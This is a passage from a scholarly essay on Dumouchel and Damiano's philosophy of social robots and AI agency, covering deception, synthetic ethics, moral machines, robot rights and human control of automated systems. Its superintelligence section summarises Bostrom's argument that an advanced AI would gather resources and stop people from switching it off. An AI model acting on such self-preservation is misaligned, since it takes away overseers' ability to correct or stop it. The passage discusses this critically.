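Researchers can compare such robots to see whether appearance or behaviour has more influence on whether people treat a machine as a partner. Damiano thinks the evidence favours behaviour. A very humanlike robot that moves wrongly puts people off, and people will often respond socially to an object that looks nothing like a person if it coordinates its movements with theirs. Hromatko and colleagues' finding about faces does not support this view. Their robots all made the same plea, so the experiment could not compare the effects of appearance and behaviour.

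Damiano also reports that users of all ages tend to see social robots as neither "alive" nor "not alive". Some of this evidence comes from Turkle, whose research is the source of the phrase "alive enough". This finding matters for the charge of deception, because someone who sees Paro this way has not simply mistaken it for a seal. She may still be wrong. Turkle would say that a machine is not alive at all, and that the people who encouraged the user's belief are not excused because she is only partly mistaken.

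Bianchini and Datteri, in their review of the Italian edition of the book, support the use of social robots in research but doubt that Dumouchel and Damiano are describing the synthetic method. Researchers using that method examine a robot's behaviour to learn whether its mechanism resembles an animal's, whereas Dumouchel and Damiano want to put a robot among people and examine what the people do. The robot needn't be based on a plausible theory for this purpose. Even a robot unlike any human being could be useful for studying how social life goes wrong.

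They also question the assumption that a physical robot is a better research tool than a computer simulation. A programmer can limit a simulation to the features of the body and its surroundings that matter in a given theory, while a robot in a real room is subject to many influences outside the theory, which makes its results harder to interpret. Finally, they argue that even if the only good explanation of how people and robots get along involves an exchange of feeling, this does not settle what feeling is, just as attributing a mind to a machine is compatible with several theories of mind.

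A category in Damiano and Dumouchel's 2020 paper partly answers the first criticism. They call an artificial system "interactively" relevant if it can engage a natural system in exchanges that scientists want to study, and they mention synthetic biologists who use artificial cells to explore how bacteria communicate. By this standard, Paro can be useful for research on human feeling even if nothing inside it works like an animal. The answer is only partial because it justifies the research, which the Sharkeys never objected to.

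### Synthetic ethics

Dumouchel also objects that the charge of deception gives engineers no guidance. In the 2018 paper he compares robots that help autistic children develop social skills with sex robots that have a setting for simulating rape. If a robot is wrong because it simulates, both are wrong for the same reason. Worse, a defender of the sex robots can say that the rape is only simulated too and hurts nobody. Dumouchel thinks that focusing on simulation misses the difference that matters, which is that the first project aims to empower vulnerable people and the second makes rape banal.

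Damiano, who wrote the next part of the paper, goes further. She argues that because people treat social robots as agents, raping a robot is still rape, even if the robot does not react as a person would. Dumouchel does not need this claim, since one can condemn the sex robot for what it encourages in its users without supposing that it is a victim. But the Sharkeys can condemn it on the same grounds, because they judge deceptions by their effects. Dumouchel's objection only works against someone who uses deception as the sole test. Turkle comes closest to this position, since she has written that such machines have no place in human relationships, but she also has other reasons for thinking so.

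Damiano and Dumouchel propose an alternative, synthetic ethics, in which philosophers join a project while engineers are still designing the robot. The team puts the robot among people under experimental conditions and watches how they treat it and how their conduct changes. It uses the results to improve the robot and to write rules for that kind of robot in that kind of setting. If people fear that a robot will isolate its owner, for example, the team asks how to build one that brings its owner together with others. Damiano and Dumouchel compare this approach to Aristotle's idea of prudence, which calls for careful attention to what is new. They distinguish synthetic ethics from attempts to program robots with moral rules.

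Bianchini and Datteri thought the book said too little about synthetic ethics, particularly about how it would benefit from treating emotion as coordination. Damiano and Dumouchel say more in their 2020 paper, but admit that the approach is "still in its infancy". They cite three related works by other people. They do not describe, in that paper or the 2018 one, an experiment of their own under the name of synthetic ethics, with participants, measurements and a result.

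Researchers could run an experiment in a care home, giving some residents Paro, others a robot that helps with the gardening, and the rest extra visits from a person. They could record how much time the residents then spend with other people, how often their families visit, what they believe about the robot, and how they react when staff take it away. For autistic children, the main thing to measure would be whether skills they learn with a robot carry over to people.

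The researchers would also have to decide in advance which results would make them give up on a robot. Damiano and Dumouchel have no such rule, and they write that the dangers of social robots should be research questions and not "a cause for rejection". They do reject the sex robot, but through argument rather than experiment.

### Paro and "pure sociality"

In 2025 Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that Paro "has no world", a doubt of his own that is unrelated to deception. A dog watches a passing fly, or chases a stick and brings it back, so its relationship with its owner involves things other than the two of them. Paro has no interests beyond its programmed interactions. Dumouchel calls a relationship with it "pure sociality" because it involves nothing except the two parties.

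Dumouchel distrusts pure sociality, although he thinks emotions arise between agents. His reason comes from Girard. When people copy each other's desires too intensely, they can lose touch with the world and become fixated on each other, as enemies do in the extreme case of violence. Dumouchel concludes that a social robot needs an objective of its own that it can pursue with people.

The case of mortal enemies is very different from that of a woman stroking a robotic seal, and Dumouchel gives no evidence that Paro's users lose interest in their surroundings. He also mentions that Paro works well in a room of twenty people who all want to look after it, where a dog would be overwhelmed. The residents there might well talk to one another about Paro, making it part of the world they share.

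He contrasts Paro with Kaspar, a robot that therapists use to train autistic children. A person or computer partly controls Kaspar. The training has specific objectives and is supposed to help the children interact with other people. Dumouchel says research suggests that autistic children interact more with Kaspar than with humans, though the reasons are unclear. He adds that researchers have tested it only in limited situations, so nobody knows its long-term effects.

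If a robot helped a widower with his garden, he would have a reason to value it that did not depend on its feelings, because the two of them really would have kept the plants alive. But the shared task would not answer Turkle's objection, since the robot could still seem to care about him, and he might still tell it about his wife.

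## What kind of agents robots and AI systems are

Dumouchel thinks that every machine that exists today, such as a gardening robot, gets its aims from the people who design and use it. He draws conclusions from this about responsibility, rights and political power. He worked out most of this argument without Damiano. In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, Dumouchel (2019) compares artificial and human intelligence and finds that they differ in how they are embodied, what autonomy they have, and whether they can judge.

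### Why no single scale ranks people and machines

Intelligence tests measure many things, including memory, reading, reasoning and speed, and psychologists combine the results into one number. Dumouchel thinks this leads people to mistakenly treat intelligence as a thing in its own right, when the word covers a cluster of loosely related abilities. The researchers who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 hoped to reproduce reasoning, perception, memory and other abilities by computer, and the field is likewise still a loose collection of techniques. But while a person's abilities all belong to one individual, there is no obvious individual who has AI's abilities, so people imagine an entity called "AI" and ask whether it is cleverer than they are.

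Dumouchel concludes that people can compare themselves with machines only ability by ability. A system may diagnose a cancer as accurately as a trained doctor, but we can't infer anything about its other abilities from that. He thinks "Can artificial intelligence surpass us?" is a bad question because the answer is obviously yes, since computers would not have been worth inventing if they calculated as slowly and carelessly as people do.

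Dumouchel is a little hasty about human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single score for intelligence is not arbitrary. But this pattern need not hold for machines.

Dumouchel also rejects the theory that thinking is computation, which implies that it hardly matters whether neurons or silicon chips carry it out. In his part of a 2018 paper with Damiano, he traces this theory to Descartes. Cognitive scientists replaced Descartes's immaterial soul with an abstract mathematical entity, and its thoughts with calculations, but they kept the idea that the mind is independent of its material. According to Dumouchel, this is why Turkle can accept that a machine might really think but not that it might really feel, since Descartes assigned feeling to the body. The argument about scales does not depend on any of this, because someone who believes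 that all thinking is computation can still deny that one number measures it.

### One body in one place

Dumouchel uses "embodiment" to mean an agent's place in the world as well as what it is made of. A person is an object in the world, can be in only one place at a time, and acts from there. Someone at a desk in Montreal can sell shares in London, but only because elaborate technical and social systems make it possible, and they still have to act where they are. What a person knows therefore concerns them. For example, they know where a chair is as someone who wants to sit on it, or at least not to walk into it.

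This matters for responsibility because each person starts actions independently and has a stake in how they turn out. We can therefore encourage, blame or punish people. It matters for disagreement because people in different places have different interests in the world and see it differently, so they can criticise one another. Dumouchel compares this with Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere*, which is about the conflict between objective knowledge and subjective experience. Dumouchel relies less on subjective experience than on the fact that there are many bodies in many places.

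Dumouchel calls most AI systems "analytical agents". An analytical agent is a piece of code that responds to data, and it can do nothing in the world without a larger system. As he pointed out to Huby and Ervas, a cash machine's customer would get nothing without the cables, the electricity supply and the people who refill the machine, even though we credit the program that approved the withdrawal. The program also cannot detect whether the customer wants the money or is being robbed.

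An analytical agent that handles millions of job applications or welfare claims applies one point of view to all of them. Dumouchel contrasts this with Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which three people who can foresee the future sometimes disagree. A single program provides no dissenting view. Further training may make things worse, because the program gets better at what it already does and its decisions can help its own predictions come true. Dumouchel thinks the people who chose to use such a program, not the program itself, should be held responsible for the harm it causes. He notes that civil law can hold them accountable even when they were not at fault.

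The self-driving car is a difficult case for this account because it has one body and acts where that body is. Dumouchel nevertheless classes it as an analytical agent, because it has no needs of its own. He explains this by comparing a tiger with a robotic lawnmower. Both adapt to their surroundings, but for the tiger adapting means surviving and reproducing, while for the lawnmower it means cutting the grass and recharging, because its maker decided so.

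So a body in one place is not enough for responsibility, which must depend mostly on having something at stake. Disagreement may require neither. A hospital could have three differently trained programs read the same scan and send the case to a doctor when their readings differ. Dumouchel could accept this, since he says that uniformity is a limit of current systems and not of all possible ones. He thinks we don't want automated systems that can change their minds.

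### Judgment and surprise

To judge can mean to apply a rule, which machines often do very well. But someone must also decide whether the rule fits the case. If a second rule settles that, we need a third to tell us when to apply the second, so eventually someone has to judge without a rule. Dumouchel is most interested in cases where a person finds a new rule in something that breaks the old one, which requires seeing that the exception is not just a mistake. A judge may do this with a precedent, or a critic with a painting unlike anything before it. He thinks current AI systems cannot do this, partly because they learn by reinforcement and have only one point of view.

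The regress of rules is a good argument against a machine that works entirely from explicit instructions, but a weaker one against a system that learns from examples, because such a system also sorts new cases without a separate rule for each. Dumouchel's claim about valuable exceptions is harder to test, since people often disagree about which exceptions were valuable.

In 2025, Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that an artificial agent operates within its designers' model of the world, and nothing outside that model exists for it. If an earthquake strikes and the model does not include earthquakes, the system carries on as before until a person steps in. He said that intelligence includes adapting to unexpected changes, and that AI systems struggle with this.

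The earthquake is a poor example of this, because the system lacks information about it. A program that receives no sign of the earthquake can't respond to it, however fast it learns, and neither can a person who hasn't heard about it.

Whether a system can adapt to a surprise it detects is a separate question, which researchers can study by giving it unfamiliar tasks without instructions. The results would not affect the argument about scales, because Dumouchel allows limited comparisons such as scores on a single test.

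### Superintelligence

Dumouchel calls questions such as whether a superintelligent machine will enslave or eliminate humanity "opium for the people", because he thinks they distract from the real concerns about AI. In a footnote he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of measuring people and machines against each other, but he does not discuss Bostrom's argument.

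That argument does not need a single scale of intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. If a machine is better than people at science, planning, programming and persuasion, it is ahead however we weigh those abilities. There may be no answer to *how much* more intelligent it is, but that would not make it much less worrying.

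Bostrom's argument also doesn't require the machine to have anything at stake in Dumouchel's sense. He argues that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Dumouchel says that an artificial system is blind to whatever its designers left out of its environment. This blindness is a nuisance in a lawnmower, but Bostrom worries about it in a system that people cannot outwit.

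Dumouchel could reply that an analytical agent has only the power that its cables, machines and human helpers give it. This is true, but it is a reason to be careful about what we connect to AI systems, not proof that the danger is imaginary. He also says that people do not want machines that do as they see fit. Bostrom would agree, but he fears that people will build such a machine by accident.

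The dismissal is also stronger than the rest of the article supports. Dumouchel says that his claims concern present-day systems and leaves open whether later ones could be more like us. He might still be right that worrying about superintelligence distracts from problems such as unfair welfare software, but he gives no evidence for this, and a government can worry about both.

Some people who want to build moral machines share Dumouchel's doubts. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) was sceptical that machines would suddenly become superhuman, and complained that many who expect this assume that intelligence is fundamentally computation. However, a machine might outperform people without thinking as they do.

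### Moral machines

In their book *Moral Machines* (2009), Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach made the best-known case for machine ethics, the attempt to build moral rules or reasoning into machines. Automated systems already help run power grids, monitor financial transactions and fight wars. According to Philosophy Now's review of the book, Wallach and Allen argue that as such systems become more autonomous, they increasingly need "ethical subroutines" to evaluate an action before carrying it out. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, which would block strikes that break the laws of war.

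Dumouchel and Damiano criticise the idea of moral machines in the last chapter of their book, and Dumouchel restates the criticism in 2019 using Kant's distinction between acting in conformity with morality and acting because morality requires it. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because cheating is bad for business merely acts in conformity with morality. Dumouchel thinks a machine with programmed moral rules can do no more than this, since to act morally it would have to be able to act immorally. The rules therefore restrict the machine's autonomy without making it a moral agent.

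He adds that moral autonomy is open-ended. The good Samaritan recognises that a stranger has a claim on him that the existing rules don't cover, and a machine limited to a finite set of rules could not do this. Robert Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), where he argues that people who want to build ethics into machines misunderstand what ethics is.

Dumouchel's requirement that a moral agent could have acted immorally is doubtful. We do not think less of someone who could not bring himself to torture a child. Today's chatbots also sometimes break the rules their makers want them to follow, since their makers train them instead of writing a rule for each case, yet few people would call them moral agents for that reason. Dumouchel's other requirement, that the agent's actions must matter to it, seems to better explain what chatbots lack.

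Wallach and Allen could accept much of this. They aim for what they call functional morality, which does not require a machine to be a full moral agent. Allen wrote in 2011 that even machines capable of following moral principles seemed a long way off. Dumouchel's argument shows that "moral machine" is a misleading name, but not that the safeguards are useless. *Moral Machines*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds that machines are easier to understand when programmers give them explicit principles. This should appeal to Dumouchel, who wants people to be able to understand their machines.

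Dumouchel also has a political objection. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey published in 2018, people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when someone was bound to die. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, Dumouchel (2019) argues that the experiment had very little to do with ethics and was essentially a market survey on whether the public would accept a dangerous technology. This description seems fair, since a carmaker might learn from the answers which rule would upset the fewest customers, but a legislator cannot use them to decide whether to allow the cars on the road.

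### Colleagues but hardly friends

In the French edition of their book, as quoted by Gilbert and colleagues, Dumouchel and Damiano distinguish agents for whom ethical and political questions arise from artificial agents that raise such questions for us. They describe the latter as invisible algorithms, spread through complex systems, that choose for themselves what to do. For example, a nurse may wonder whether to tell a patient the truth. A program that ranks patients for treatment doesn't consider such questions, but the hospital has to ask whether to use it.

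Dumouchel and Damiano say that the agents for whom questions arise may be "natural or artificial", so they could include social robots. According to the publisher's summary of their book, they also expect effective social robots to be able to change the rules of their dealings with people. By 2019 Dumouchel was writing that no machine we now deal with meets the conditions for being a moral agent, and that we want "mechanical slaves". The two positions are compatible if the book describes robots that nobody has built yet, but he had become much less hopeful about social robots.

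In a 2022 interview with Gilbert and colleagues, Dumouchel argued that robots are not vulnerable. Sartre and Merleau-Ponty had distinguished the body as a person lives it from the body as scientists study it. Dumouchel is more interested in the body as another person sees it. When you turn your attention to me, he says, I discover that I am exposed to you and that you can hurt me. He defines being vulnerable as being fragile and having a stake in one's own fragility. A robot can break, but it has no stake in whether it does. Similarly, a person in a dull lecture has an interest in not being bored, whereas a robot could sit through it indefinitely.

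The book had predicted that substitutes would inevitably be both rivals and allies, as other people are. In 2022 Dumouchel said instead that robots take an interest only in what we tell them to, so if we copy desires from them, we do so much as we copy them from advertisements. An advertisement can make us want a car, but it does not compete with us for it.

Robots can still fill social roles. Dumouchel referred to work by Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids on whether a robot can be a good colleague. We may value a colleague who is responsible and pleasant to his team even if we know he treats his wife badly, but we would not easily accept this in a friend. Dumouchel thinks we might be able to build robots that are good colleagues, but friendship with them seems improbable for now.

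Dumouchel has given two reasons for rejecting robot rights. In 2019 he followed the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom rights protect a person's most important needs. He argued that artificial agents have no needs of their own, so it makes little sense to give them rights, although he did not rule out that we might one day have obligations to machines that had needs. In 2025 he told Huby and Ervas that debates about robot rights are a way of avoiding more pressing political problems. The first reason is better because it would apply even if nobody were using the debates to avoid those problems.

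It also brings him close to DeLancey's view that only sentient or living beings deserve moral respect. DeLancey gets a daily sales call from "Stacey", a recording in which the caller pretends to have dropped the phone and apologises. He says that deleting every copy of Stacey would harm nobody, and nothing in Dumouchel's later work contradicts this.

These later views fit only part of the 2018 paper. In Dumouchel's own part of it, Damiano and Dumouchel call our exchanges with social robots a limited but genuine form of social relationship. This is still defensible, because a person may really depend on a robot colleague and adjust to it, even if the robot does not care how things turn out. Damiano's claim in the same paper that a user can violate a robot does not fit, because it is hard to see how anyone could violate something with no interests or vulnerability. Dumouchel could say that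 the user violates a social relationship and not the robot, but then the user would be wronging other people.

### Who controls the machine

Since about 2019 Dumouchel has worried more about who owns machines than about what they are. In the 2025 interview with Huby and Ervas, he said that a robot such as Paro interacts with a few people at a time, in a particular place, while ChatGPT and search engines interact with millions of people everywhere and give them all the same response. This centralises knowledge and gives great power to the companies that own these systems. He is most surprised that this is happening openly and few people seem to notice.

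Chatbot users do not literally all get the same response, because the answer depends on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and chance. But one company still decides how to train the system that produces all the answers, which is enough for Dumouchel's argument. His contrast with robots is weaker, because if a care-home robot gets its conversation from a company's central AI model, only its body is local.

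Dumouchel's remedy comes partly from the philosophy of science. Scientists rely on machines that take measurements no person could, but they check and interpret the results, as a biologist does with the output of a gene sequencer. Dumouchel thinks the rest of society has become much less critical and often accepts what a machine produces without asking when the machine is reliable.

Dumouchel therefore favours what the engineers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call joint cognitive systems, in which a person and a machine do a task together, as a surgeon and a computer may during an operation. Designers of such a system have to connect two different kinds of knowledge, a point he credits to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied how people used photocopiers at Xerox. The person should be able to understand why the machine gives an answer, know what it will do next, and stop it if necessary.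 Dumouchel thinks such designs give workers more power, because the system works only if they bring their own skills, while full automation takes power away from them. A company's choice between the two is political and economic.

His example of failure is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had one crash in 2018 and another in 2019. It had an automatic system that was supposed to push the nose down when the plane was climbing too steeply. By Dumouchel's account, Boeing made the system fully autonomous, so the pilots could not override it when it malfunctioned, and neither the pilots nor the system had the information the other had. He overstates the pilots' lack of control, since they had switches that cut power to the motor the system used. But Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual, and the crew of the first plane did not know it existed.

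This is hard to reconcile with the substitute described in the 2017 book, which needs some autonomy and authority. A robot child-minder could not do its job if the child could switch it off whenever the robot said no. The parents would need to be able to stop it, and perhaps the child would too, if it malfunctioned while they were out.
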